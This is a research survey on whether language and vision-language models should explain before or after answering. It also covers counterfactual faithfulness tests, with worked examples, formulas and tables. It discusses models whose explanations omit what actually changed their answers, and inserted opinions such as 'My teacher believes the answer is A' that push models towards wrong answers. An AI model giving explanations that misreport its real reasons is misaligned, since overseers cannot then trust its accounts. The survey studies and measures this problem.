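Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tried both orders with ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. The explanation was a score for each word, and the answer was whether the review was positive. ChatGPT got 85% right when it scored the words first, 88% when it answered first and 92% when it answered without scoring. Huang and colleagues suggest that scores for separate words don't capture the reasoning in sentiment analysis, so basing the answer on them makes it less accurate.

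The two orders differ by only three sentences out of 100, which could easily be chance. The prompts were also worded differently. In the answer-first prompt, ChatGPT had to rate how important each word was "to your classification". For a review praising a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", it gave "conflicted" −0.5 when it scored the words before classifying the review and 0.8 when it scored them afterwards. It may have scored sentiment in the first case and importance in the second. Huang and colleagues say that the two prompts amount to two different models.

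*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) reports that more recent multimodal models also classify images less accurately when they have to explain their answers, though this wasn't true of every model. On one texture dataset, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 86.1% with a structured form of explanation. These tests measure how explaining affects accuracy but don't address whether the explanation should come before or after the answer.

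### Graders that justify before or after scoring

Developers often use language models to grade essays, conversations or other models' output. The score takes the place of the label, and the model can justify it before or after giving it.

Two papers favoured giving the reasons first. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), analysing a conversation before rating it gave better results on 85% of the evaluation metrics. When the rating came first, the reasons did not always match it. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) swapped only the "score" and "reasons" fields in a sample output. This significantly changed the scores, but didn't necessarily make them more accurate.

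Later results suggest the opposite. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) adapted an existing grading prompt that asked for the explanation first. The grader, OLMo 2 32B, agreed more closely with human annotators when the prompt asked for the score first. This order also reduced the output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10, since the grader could stop after the score.

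*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) found that a trained essay grader gave more stable scores and better rationales when it scored first. But the teacher model that wrote the training rationales had already received the correct scores, which puts a grader that explains first at the same disadvantage as in Su and colleagues' dementia experiment. This result therefore can't show which order is better for a grader that is prompted without being trained.

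Psychologists face a similar choice when they use models to classify what people write. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, tested both chain of thought and explanations placed after the labels in the worked examples. They suggest that models give more weight to whatever comes last in an example, so an explanation counts for more when it follows the label. Neither technique gave more than small, inconsistent improvements. Changing the definitions and instructions mattered far more, raising agreement with human coders by up to 65% from an ineffective prompt to the best one. Differences of a few points between two orders are therefore hard to interpret unless the rest of the wording is identical.

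### Which explanations to put in the examples

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues varied the source of the explanations in the worked examples instead of the order. They tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral 7B. The accuracies below are averaged over the four models, and the last column uses explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after being given the correct label.

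| Task | Answer only | Reasoning first | Six examples, no explanations | Six examples with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 76.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
| e-SNLI | 59.3 | 59.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| Causal judgment | 58.7 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 56.6 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 80.1 |
| Boolean expressions | 51.6 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 24.6 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 76.8 |

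Reasoning first made almost no difference on ECQA and e-SNLI, the kinds of task researchers had most often used to compare the two orders. It helped a great deal with Boolean expressions, which a model can evaluate one part at a time. The gain on GSM8K looks even larger, but examples without explanations produced most of that gain, so the answer-only score may partly reflect trouble with the answer format.

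The gain on the sarcasm task is harder to explain. Reasoning first added almost 19 points, even though choosing the sarcastic sentence from two nearly identical ones doesn't obviously involve intermediate results. Perhaps writing out what each sentence implies makes them easier to compare. If so, "tasks with several steps" includes more than arithmetic and logic.

Dhaini and colleagues also swapped explanations between the worked examples, much as Kumar and Talukdar did with NILE. With GPT-4o-mini's explanations, accuracy on e-SNLI was 16.2 points lower than in prompts with matching explanations. With human explanations, it was 10.6 points lower on e-SNLI but barely changed on ECQA. The matching prompts also used examples selected for faithful explanations, which may account for some of the drop. Still, the models seem to use the content of the explanations in a prompt, not just their format,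 and that content can influence a model's answer even when it answers before explaining.

### What a difference in accuracy shows

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports how many individual answers changed, which most of these studies leave out. In a vision-language task, a 7-billion-parameter model had to choose one statement from several. Giving the answer before the reasoning lowered its error rate from 9.2% to 5.0%. Of its 500 answers, 39 changed: 29 from wrong to right, 8 from right to wrong, and 2 from one wrong statement to another.

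The difference in accuracy measures only the net change, here 21 more correct answers. If the new order had corrected 18 errors and introduced 18, accuracy would have stayed the same even though at least 36 answers had changed. Equal accuracy, as on ECQA, is therefore poor evidence that a rationale has no influence. A loss of accuracy can also be evidence of influence, as in Jang and Lukasiewicz's experiments.

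Some of the difference may also come from outputs that ran out of space before reaching an answer. In a related test with another model, this happened to 3.2% of the explain-first outputs. Excluding them lowered the error rate only from 9.8% to 9.3%, so they explained little of the gap. Studies that don't check for this could still mistake unfinished outputs for bad reasoning.

Even a large, clean difference doesn't show which part of a rationale mattered, or whether the rationale gives the real reason for a particular answer. Wei and colleagues' controls come closest, because they rule out the worked examples and the extra computation as explanations for the average gain. But LaMDA's reasoning may still have had no effect on some of its correct answers. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) also notes that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. *Post-Hoc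 Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) measures the gain in accuracy separately from whether the answer changes when someone edits the reasoning.

### When the printed order is not the real order

A prompt controls the order of generation only if the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in a stretch of text gradually and can finalize later words before earlier ones. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests such models with two matched prompts, one asking for the reasoning first and the other for the answer first.

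*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) shows that a diffusion model can finalize its answer before finishing the reasoning printed above it. The output looks like explain-then-predict, but the finished reasoning can't have determined the answer. The experimenters reserved a place for the answer and made the model fill it in later. All three models they tested were more accurate with this delay than with an equal delay for part of the reasoning. However, reserving the place had made the models commit to an answer earlier, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use.

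## Inserting words into the input and checking the explanation, in both orders

The prompting experiments mostly compared how often each order gave the right answer. Researchers can also compare the orders by changing the input slightly and checking whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer. This test requires only an answer and an explanation, so it works whichever comes first.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic method, the counterfactual test, in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*:

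1. Give the model an input and record its label.
2. Insert a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and run the model again.
3. If the label changes, look for the inserted word in the new explanation. If the word is missing, count the explanation as unfaithful.

Siegel and colleagues give an example with the premise "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and the hypothesis "The horses are scrawny." Llama 2 70B answered "neutral". When they changed "four horses" to "four joyous horses", it answered "contradiction" and explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The inference is strange, but the explanation passes the test because it includes the word that changed the answer.

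Qwen 2.5 72B failed the test in an example from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025). An older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but did not mention the inserted word that had changed its answer.

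The test doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals. The two inputs differ by one word, and with greedy decoding the output doesn't vary by chance, so if the label changes, the inserted word must have changed it. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because an explanation can name the inserted word and still leave out or misreport everything else that mattered.

### Passing by copying the input

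A model can pass the test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The explanation then always contains the inserted word but doesn't show which words mattered.

Something close to this happens on ECQA, where the human explanations go through every answer option. In one example, the word "callous" was inserted into a question about where a person might play an acoustic guitar at a birthday party. Llama 2 70B still answered "a house", but its explanation repeated "callous" for all five options. Siegel and colleagues found that Llama 2's explanations failed the counterfactual test in only 24% to 32% of cases on ECQA, compared with 69% to 82% on ComVE. The ECQA explanations passed more often mainly because they mentioned most inserted words, whether or not the words had any effect.

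The test also ignores any change that leaves the top label in place. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not. When Siegel and colleagues changed "business restaurant" to "halal business restaurant" in a question about where such a restaurant would be, the probability of "business sector" fell from 84.6% to 41.9%, but it was still the most probable answer. The counterfactual test would therefore discard the case.

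### Correlating influence with mentions

Siegel and colleagues proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT) to fix both problems. It uses every insertion and measures how far each one moved the label probabilities. The measure is the total variation distance, where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the insertion:

TVD = ½ Σ |p(y) − p′(y)|, summed over the labels y

In the horse example, "neutral" fell from 75.0% to 4.9%, "contradiction" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%, and "entailment" stayed at 0.1%. The distance is about 0.70.

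CCT is the Pearson correlation between this distance and a variable that is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. If m is the share of explanations that mention the word, this works out as:

CCT = √(m(1 − m)) × (mean TVD when mentioned − mean TVD when not mentioned) / (standard deviation of TVD)

The score lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if explanations tend to mention the more influential words and around zero if mentions are unrelated to influence, so a model can no longer score well by mentioning everything.

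Computing TVD requires label probabilities, which developers of proprietary models often don't provide. The 2025 paper therefore introduced phi-CCT, which replaces the distance with a simple yes or no: did the top label change? Suppose researchers make 100 insertions, with these results:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Label stays the same | 16 | 64 | 80 |
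| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is called phi:

φ = (12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) = 640 / 1,796 ≈ 0.36

The original counterfactual test uses only the first row and gives an unfaithfulness rate of 8 in 20, or 40%. A model that copied its input into every explanation would have 20 mentions in the first row and 80 in the second. Its unfaithfulness rate would be zero, but it would not score well on phi, because its mentions would not vary and so could not correlate with anything.

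Across all settings in the 2025 paper, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT, while the original counterfactual test accounted for 9%.

### Llama 2 in both orders

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues ran the test on three sizes of Llama 2, each prompted in both orders. These were base models, without instruction training, and they imitated the human explanations in the 20 worked examples. The examples stayed the same before and after each insertion. To avoid nonsense, Siegel and colleagues kept only the 20% of insertions that a chat version of Llama 2 70B judged most natural.

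The accuracies are percentages and come from the original inputs, before any insertion.

| Model | Order | Accuracy, e-SNLI | Accuracy, ECQA | Accuracy, ComVE | CCT, e-SNLI | CCT, ECQA | CCT, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | label first | 57.7 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| | explanation first | 47.6 | 55.2 | 52.4 | 0.141 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| 13B | label first | 67.1 | 68.0 | 75.6 | 0.227 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
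| | explanation first | 55.5 | 71.4 | 75.8 | 0.189 | 0.036 | 0.201 |
| 70B | label first | 85.5 | 79.7 | 97.7 | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |
| | explanation first | 74.9 | 77.8 | 98.5 | 0.304 | 0.038 | 0.238 |

CCT is higher with the label first in five of the nine comparisons and with the explanation first in the other four. At all three sizes, it is higher with the label first on e-SNLI and with the explanation first on ComVE. On ECQA the better order depends on the model, but every score there is below 0.1, and Siegel and colleagues published the scores without confidence intervals.

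The original counterfactual test gives similar results. Label-first explanations were unfaithful less often at every model size on e-SNLI and ECQA, while explain-first explanations did better at every size on ComVE. For the 70B model on e-SNLI, 29.3% of the label-first explanations were unfaithful by this test, compared with 37.2% of the explain-first ones.

The e-SNLI result may have more to do with accuracy than with explanations. Explaining first lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by 10 to 12 points, and the later work with many more models found that more accurate models score higher on tests of this kind. A straight line between the label-first results for the 13B and 70B models gives a CCT of about 0.305 at 74.9% accuracy. The explain-first 70B model had that accuracy and scored 0.304. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the label-first 7B model doesn't fit it, but a model that does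 the task worse in one order could easily explain itself worse in that order too.

Accuracy can't explain the ComVE result in the same way, because the two orders are within three points of each other at every size. But the ComVE task is to say which of two sentences violates common sense, and an inserted word can leave both sentences odd, or neither. The label may then change because the question no longer has a clear answer.

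### How explaining first changes the measurement

Even if the two orders were equally accurate, they would be hard to compare. An inserted word can affect the label directly in either order, but when the explanation comes first, the word can also change the explanation, which can then change the label.

This affects the measured distance. In the truck example, the explain-first model answers "entailment" with probability 0.9 after rationale e1 and 0.2 after rationale e2. If an inserted word lowers the probability of e1 from 0.55 to 0.45 and has no other effect, the probability of "entailment" averaged over both rationales falls from 0.585 to 0.515, a shift of 0.07. But Siegel and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the model would write e1 before the insertion and e2 after it, and the measured probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.2, a shift of 0.7. A label-first model with the same joint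 distribution would show the shift of 0.07.

Greedy decoding can also understate the shift. If the insertion lowered the probability of e1 from 0.9 to 0.6, the average would shift by 0.21, but the greedy model would write e1 both times and the measured shift would be zero.

The distances should tend towards the extremes under explain-first prompting, and Siegel and colleagues saw this in the 2025 data. Models were more confident in a label that followed an explanation, so fewer insertions had a moderate effect.

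In the 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues also recomputed the scores with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranking of the distances, not their size. The label-first advantage of the 70B model on e-SNLI shrank from 0.107 to 0.021. For the 13B model it reversed, with 0.180 for label first and 0.207 for explanation first. The explain-first advantage on ComVE remained at all three model sizes. This suggests that most of the label-first advantage on e-SNLI comes from the size of the largest shifts, the part of the measurement that order is most likely to distort.

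A high CCT score can also arise in two different ways depending on the order, and CCT does not distinguish between these ways. A label-first model that has just switched to "contradiction" has to explain that label, and may mention "joyous" because it is the new word available. An explain-first model might mention the joyous horses for no particular reason and then answer "contradiction" because of what it wrote.

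### Naming a word and depending on an explanation

CCT measures explanatory faithfulness, specifically whether explanations name the words that influenced the label. It doesn't measure whether the label depends on the explanation.

An explanation can fail this test even when the answer depends on it. In the greyish building example, suppose an explain-first model reads the altered input, writes that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and answers "entailment" entirely because of that sentence. Replacing the sentence would change the answer, but the explanation would still fail the test because it doesn't mention "greyish".

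Llama 2 70B had the highest CCT of any setting, 0.411, on e-SNLI when it answered before explaining. Those explanations could not have influenced the labels, because the labels came first.

The test uses string matching to check whether an explanation mentions the inserted word, so it misses synonyms. It counts an explanation as mentioning the word even if the explanation calls the word irrelevant or uses it in a nonsensical argument. The test can also miss a word's importance to the prediction. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the label, inserting a second one will hardly change the probabilities, although the model may rely on both.

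### Seventy-five models

The 2025 paper extended the tests to 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Forty-one were instruction-tuned and 34 were base models. Siegel and colleagues gave each instruction-tuned model 20 versions of the prompt, which combined the two orders, worked examples with or without human explanations, and five options for the length instruction, ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and including no instruction. They made 20,000 insertions for each dataset and filtered them more strictly than before, keeping the most natural 5%.

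They found that correlation is a less neutral measure than it first appeared. Let h be the share of label-changing insertions that the explanations mention, f the share of the other insertions that they mention, and k the number of label-changing insertions divided by the number of others. Then:

φ = √k × (h − f) / √((hk + f) × ((1 − h)k + 1 − f))

In the table of 100 insertions, h is 0.6, f is 0.2 and k is 0.25, which gives 0.36 again. If half of the insertions had changed the label, the same h and f would give 0.41. With Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the label, and at that rate the same h and f would give 0.12. The explanations would be equally informative about influence in all three cases.

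When label changes are rare, the score also penalises long explanations. Suppose the rate of label changes is still 1.4%, and a model's short explanations mention 30% of the influential words and 5% of the others, while its long ones mention 80% and 50%. The gap between the two percentages is wider for the long explanations, but their φ is 0.07, compared with 0.13 for the short ones. Siegel and colleagues saw the same effect in practice when Qwen 2.5 72B scored higher on both CCT and phi-CCT after they asked it to be concise.

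Length also seems to explain much of the difference between base models and instruction-tuned ones. Base models scored highest on e-SNLI, where the human explanations they imitated were short, while instruction-tuned models scored highest on ECQA, where the human explanations are long. Often the two kinds of model were at different points on the same trade-off between mentioning more influential words and mentioning fewer irrelevant ones.

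The two orders can also differ in CCT even if their explanations are equally good at separating influential words from the rest, because one order may lead to longer explanations or make the label change more or less often. A fairer comparison would report h and f separately for each order.

Siegel and colleagues proposed a score, F-AUROC, built from those two rates. They plot h against f for each of the five length instructions and measure the area under the outline of the points. A model whose mentions carry no information scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The score doesn't depend on how rare label changes are, and it doesn't reward a model for being brief.

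On F-AUROC, larger models scored higher than smaller ones within each family, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the task. The published bars and trends average over both orders, so they don't compare the two. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar trend with a different test, in which models edit the input themselves and then classify the edited version. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with model size and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

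Siegel and colleagues note that, on commonsense questions, the reason a person would find most plausible is often also the best way to get the answer. A capable model trained to write plausible explanations might therefore name the right factors without reporting on its own decision process. They caution that the trend may not hold where a plausible explanation would leave out something that influenced the answer, such as a bias that people would object to.

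*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which Siegel co-wrote, argues that tests of this general kind don't scale to frontier models, because those models are harder to push towards a different answer.

### Training models to name what changed their answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned phi-CCT into a training signal in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

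The models always answered first. For each altered input, Cheah and colleagues gave the model its own new answer and trained it only on the explanation that followed. Some insertions were random words, as before, and others were opinions pointing to a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A."

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on e-SNLI and on Social-IQA, a set of questions about social situations. They then tested the models on new questions from both datasets and on two others, ComVE and StrategyQA. The figures are phi-CCT scores.

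| Model | Insertion | Before training | After training | After training, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3 8B | random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 8B | opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

Training clearly helped on the datasets used in training. The improvement carried over to other datasets for inserted opinions, particularly with Qwen, but hardly at all for random words. Training on one kind of insertion also helped little with the other. The largest such effect was 0.178, for Llama, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind Llama was trained on. In the results table, Llama is trained on opinions and tested on random words, while in the discussion it is the reverse.

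These scores aren't comparable with those for Llama 2. Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the insertions changed the answer, which tends to raise φ. Before training, they also worked out which insertions changed the answer, and they didn't measure how far the model's answers drifted during training. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from this drift.

In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random words, Qwen's predictions had a correlation of 0.552 with whether the answer had actually changed. But when asked to explain an answer, the fine-tuned models still tended not to mention the influential word. A model can apparently learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it in its explanations.

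The results are still useful evidence about order, because training made label-first explanations much better at naming what had changed the label. Cheah and colleagues didn't train an explain-first version, so the study doesn't show whether training would have helped that order more or less.

Part of the gain may also come from changes in wording. In one example, the premise described a model posing as a soccer player and the hypothesis had her "doing a shoot". Inserting "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "maybe". The untrained Qwen explained that the second statement "introduces the idea of smiling", which the premise didn't mention. This was a fair description of the change, but it earned no reward because the scoring program didn't count "smiling" as a form of "smilingly". After training on opinions, Qwen gave much the same explanation but used the exact word "smilingly",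 and received the full reward.

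## Swapping the order in vision-language models

Many comparisons of the two orders also change the prompt's wording or the training. In a 2026 experiment, Liang and colleagues kept nearly everything else fixed. They tested vision-language models, which read images and text and reply in text. Their two prompts give the same instruction and ask for a reply in JSON, a structured format with named fields. One prompt puts the "rationale" field before the "answer" field, and the other puts it after. The model writes both fields in a single response, without any other reasoning first.

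There was some reason to expect a small effect. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA model, reports 90.92% accuracy on the ScienceQA question set after training LLaVA to give reasons first, and 89.77% after training it to answer first. Liang and colleagues tested the later LLaVA-1.5 and a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, on three datasets:

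- A-OKVQA has questions about photographs that need outside knowledge, each with four options. Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *A-OKVQA*, also collected human rationales for it.
- e-SNLI-VE is the photograph version of e-SNLI, with the same three labels.
- Winoground pairs two images with two captions that use the same words for different relations. Each item becomes four questions: two give a caption and ask which image fits, and two give an image and ask which caption fits.

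They also fine-tuned both models. Each training example has an input x, a correct answer y and a rationale e, and the model learns to write the same rationale text in both positions. The training minimises the average of

L = −[log P(e, y | x) + log P(y, e | x)]

where the first term has the rationale before the answer and the second has it after. One model therefore learns both orders at once.

### Results in the two orders

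The e-SNLI-VE figures below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of items the model gives a label that really have it) and recall (the share of items with that label that the model finds). "Agree" is the percentage of items on which the model gave the same answer in both orders.

| | Qwen, rationale first | Qwen, answer first | Agree | LLaVA, rationale first | LLaVA, answer first | Agree |
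|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before fine-tuning** | | | | | | |
| Entailment | 81.3 | 81.7 | 83.9 | 63.3 | 67.2 | 88.3 |
| Neutral | 55.1 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 69.0 |
| Contradiction | 79.2 | 52.1 | 58.1 | 62.4 | 75.6 | 63.5 |
| **After fine-tuning** | | | | | | |
| Entailment | 83.4 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 89.3 |
| Neutral | 71.0 | 73.5 | 86.3 | 67.6 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| Contradiction | 87.4 | 88.4 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 86.4 | 92.4 |

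On contradictions, Qwen scored 27 points higher with the rationale first, while LLaVA scored 13 points higher with the answer first. On neutral items, Qwen's scores for the two orders differed by only a point, but its answer changed with the order on almost 30% of the items.

Order mattered less on A-OKVQA. On the 1,075 easy questions, neither model's accuracy differed by more than two points between the two orders. The gaps were larger on the hard questions, but there are only 70 of them. Before fine-tuning, Qwen got three more of these right with the rationale first (80.0% against 75.7%), and LLaVA got seven more right with the answer first, a ten-point difference.

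The same model also doesn't always do better in the same order. The Qwen model that gained so much from explaining first on contradictions made fewer errors when it answered first in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) compared reasoning first with giving only an answer, and found that reasoning first lowered Qwen 3.5-VL's score on visual puzzles by about 4 points and raised MiMo VL's by almost 9.

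### Should a faithful rationale make the order irrelevant?

Liang and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely the model's answers agree between the two orders. They reason that if a rationale reflects how the model reaches its answer, moving the rationale should barely affect the answer. Large differences would indicate that the rationales are not causally grounded in the model's decisions.

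This inference makes some sense for explanatory faithfulness, since a model might work out both its answer and its reason before writing anything, then report them accurately in either order. But for causal faithfulness, the inference is backwards. If a rationale written first drives the answer, some answers should change when the model has to answer without it.

The 2022 chain-of-thought experiments show how badly the inference can fail. On the last-letter task, LaMDA scored 77.5% when it reasoned before answering and zero when it reasoned afterward, so the two orders must have disagreed on at least 77.5% of the items. The agreement measure would rate the reasoning LaMDA gave before answering as very unfaithful, even though LaMDA clearly relied on it.

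*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used almost the same measurement in 2023 but interpreted it the opposite way. It compared a model's answers with and without a chain of thought, and took identical answers as a sign that the model hadn't needed the reasoning. The answer-first prompt is close to the condition without reasoning, apart from any effect of the instruction to explain. Under the 2023 interpretation, a score of 93% would therefore count as low faithfulness rather than high.

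In their method, Liang and colleagues treat sensitivity to order as evidence against a causal connection, but in their conclusion they cite the same sensitivity as evidence that explanations "interact directly with the reasoning process".

Agreement between the two orders is easier to defend as a test of whether a model is consistent. Xie (2024) used it this way in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, after noticing that several models answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and then gave reasons for the wrong answer. In a small trial, GPT-3.5 gave different answers in the two orders on 7 of 30 questions. If a question has one correct answer, a disagreement proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but it doesn't show which one, or whether either rationale influenced its answer.

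### Why the orders can agree

One A-OKVQA question shows a photograph of an airport and asks what the orange vehicles are for. The options are police, shuttle, passengers and air traffic, and the correct answer is air traffic. Qwen answered "shuttle" in both orders, before and after fine-tuning. But in its first rationale-first reply, the answer hardly followed from the rationale, which said the vehicles were not "police cars, shuttles for passengers, or part of air traffic control systems".

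Fine-tuned LLaVA chose "air traffic" in both orders. When it answered first, its rationale was that the vehicles were passenger shuttles. Again, getting the same answer in both orders is not evidence that the rationale describes the reason for the answer.

The two orders can also agree because of a fixed bias. When LLaVA had to match a Winoground caption to one of two images, it nearly always chose the first image. In both orders, it scored about 95% when the first image was correct and 0.8% when the second was, and the orders agreed on 98.7% of items. Liang and colleagues recognise this as a position bias. LLaVA-1.5 also gives constant answers under other format changes. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), putting the question before the image made it answer "Yes" to everything on three benchmarks, including Winoground.

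Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tried to correct for such biases when comparing answers with and without reasoning. They divided the rate of agreement by a second rate:

normalised agreement = A / N

Here A is how often the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and N is how often it picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. With two options, a model that always picks the first has A = 1 and N = 1, so its score is 1. A model that is always right also has A = 1, but a random shuffle leaves the correct answer in the same place only half the time, so N = 0.5 and its score is 2.

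The correction separates a fixed bias from real ability, but it doesn't isolate faithfulness. Across the models Bentham and colleagues tested, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the normalised score, compared with 2.5% in the raw score. They suggest that a capable model's weights may already contain the knowledge that a chain of thought would supply. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that when a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, it usually already had a strong belief about the question.

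Even when the answers agree, the explanations can reveal different things. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapted CCT to images by removing one object from each photograph and checking whether the explanations mentioned it. The explain-first prompt also asked for step-by-step thinking, so order wasn't the only difference between the prompts.

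All eight models scored higher when they answered first, on both A-OKVQA and the visual entailment dataset SNLI-VE, by an average of 0.119. The models gave the same answer to the original photograph in both orders on 60% to 91% of items. On those items alone, the advantage was still 0.110, so most of the difference between the explanations remained even when the answers matched.

### Why the orders can disagree

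A helpful rationale is one possible source of disagreement and may explain Qwen's gain on contradictions. Describing the photograph first may help Qwen detect a conflict with the sentence, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Giving the rationale first can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA answered the question about the orange vehicles correctly when it answered first. When it gave the rationale first, it wrote that they were probably shuttles or trucks carrying passengers or luggage, and then chose "shuttle". Individual answers in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* suggest that this can happen often. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered first instead of giving the rationale first, 44 of 500 answers changed from wrong to right and 14 changed from right to wrong.

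Changing the order sometimes just replaces one bias with another. With the rationale first, Qwen matched Winoground captions to images correctly 71.5% of the time when the first image was right and 55.5% when the second was. With the answer first, the figures were 42.5% and 82.5%. Average accuracy was almost the same in the two orders (63.5% and 62.5%), but Qwen's preference for a position changed much more. If every reply named one of the two images, Qwen chose the first image 58% of the time with the rationale first and 30% with the answer first.

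Formatting failures also cause disagreements. Liang and colleagues found many more of these failures when the rationale came first. Qwen sometimes replied that none of the options fitted, or wrote out a caption instead of its label. *PRISM-Bench* also found that reasoning first sometimes used up the output limit before the model reached an answer.

When LLaVA had to choose a caption for the second image in Winoground, it was right 8.5% of the time with the rationale first and 0.7% with the answer first. With only two captions available, two wrong choices must be the same, so the orders should have agreed on at least 90.8% of the items. The reported agreement is only 63.2%, so many replies must have named neither caption in a form the scoring program could use. On the matching question for the first image, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 90.2% with the answer first to 44.5% with the rationale first,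 and unusable replies may explain part of that drop.

A small amount of disagreement between the two orders may mean nothing. As a control, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* passed 500 photographs through the image editor with an instruction to preserve their content. Qwen3.5-9B still changed 3.6% of its answers when it answered first and 8.0% when it explained first. A comparison of orders needs such a baseline to show how often answers change after a trivial change to the input, even when the order stays the same.

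### Why fine-tuning raised agreement

Fine-tuning raised agreement on e-SNLI-VE contradictions from 58.1% to 93.5% for Qwen and from 63.5% to 92.4% for LLaVA. Liang and colleagues attribute the increase to the rationales in the training data, which they say align explanations with predictions. But fine-tuning also trains the models to give the same correct answer in both orders, so agreement could rise even if they ignored every rationale.

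Higher accuracy also raises the minimum agreement between the two orders. If the orders have accuracies a and b, they must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the items. Two orders that are each 95% accurate therefore agree on at least 90% of the items, regardless of the rationales. Fine-tuning also removed most of the formatting failures. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on answers alone would have shown how much the rationales added.

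On Winoground, fine-tuning could have the opposite effect. On the question where LLaVA had scored 0.8%, its accuracy rose to 50.5% with the rationale first and 65.0% with the answer first, while agreement fell from 98.7% to 52.5%. Fine-tuning removed LLaVA's fixed preference for the first image but did not teach it to match captions reliably. Agreement is therefore not a measure of faithfulness, because it was higher when the model always chose the first image.

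Fine-tuning also put the rationale-first order at a disadvantage, because whoever wrote the training rationales already knew the correct answers. Schwenk and colleagues asked crowd workers to explain why a particular answer was correct. For e-SNLI-VE and Winoground, Liang and colleagues had Qwen write the rationales from the correct answers, and checked that the e-SNLI-VE rationales led to the right label. Su and colleagues' dementia experiment had the same mismatch. It may explain why, after fine-tuning, both models scored 1 to 5 points higher on all three e-SNLI-VE labels when they answered first.

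### Adding a swapped rationale

To test whether the answer depends on the rationale, an experimenter has to change the rationale but keep its position fixed. In the orange vehicles example, one could keep the photograph, the question and the rationale-first format, but replace the model's rationale with one that supports "police". The model would then fill in only the answer field, which would also prevent most formatting failures.

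| What the model does | Do the two orders agree? | Likely effect of the swapped rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its rationale | yes | none |
| Always prefers one position | yes | none |
| Settles on an answer and a reason before writing | yes | little or none |
| Relies on a helpful rationale | often not | answer changes, usually for the worse |
| Relies on a harmful rationale | often not | answer changes |

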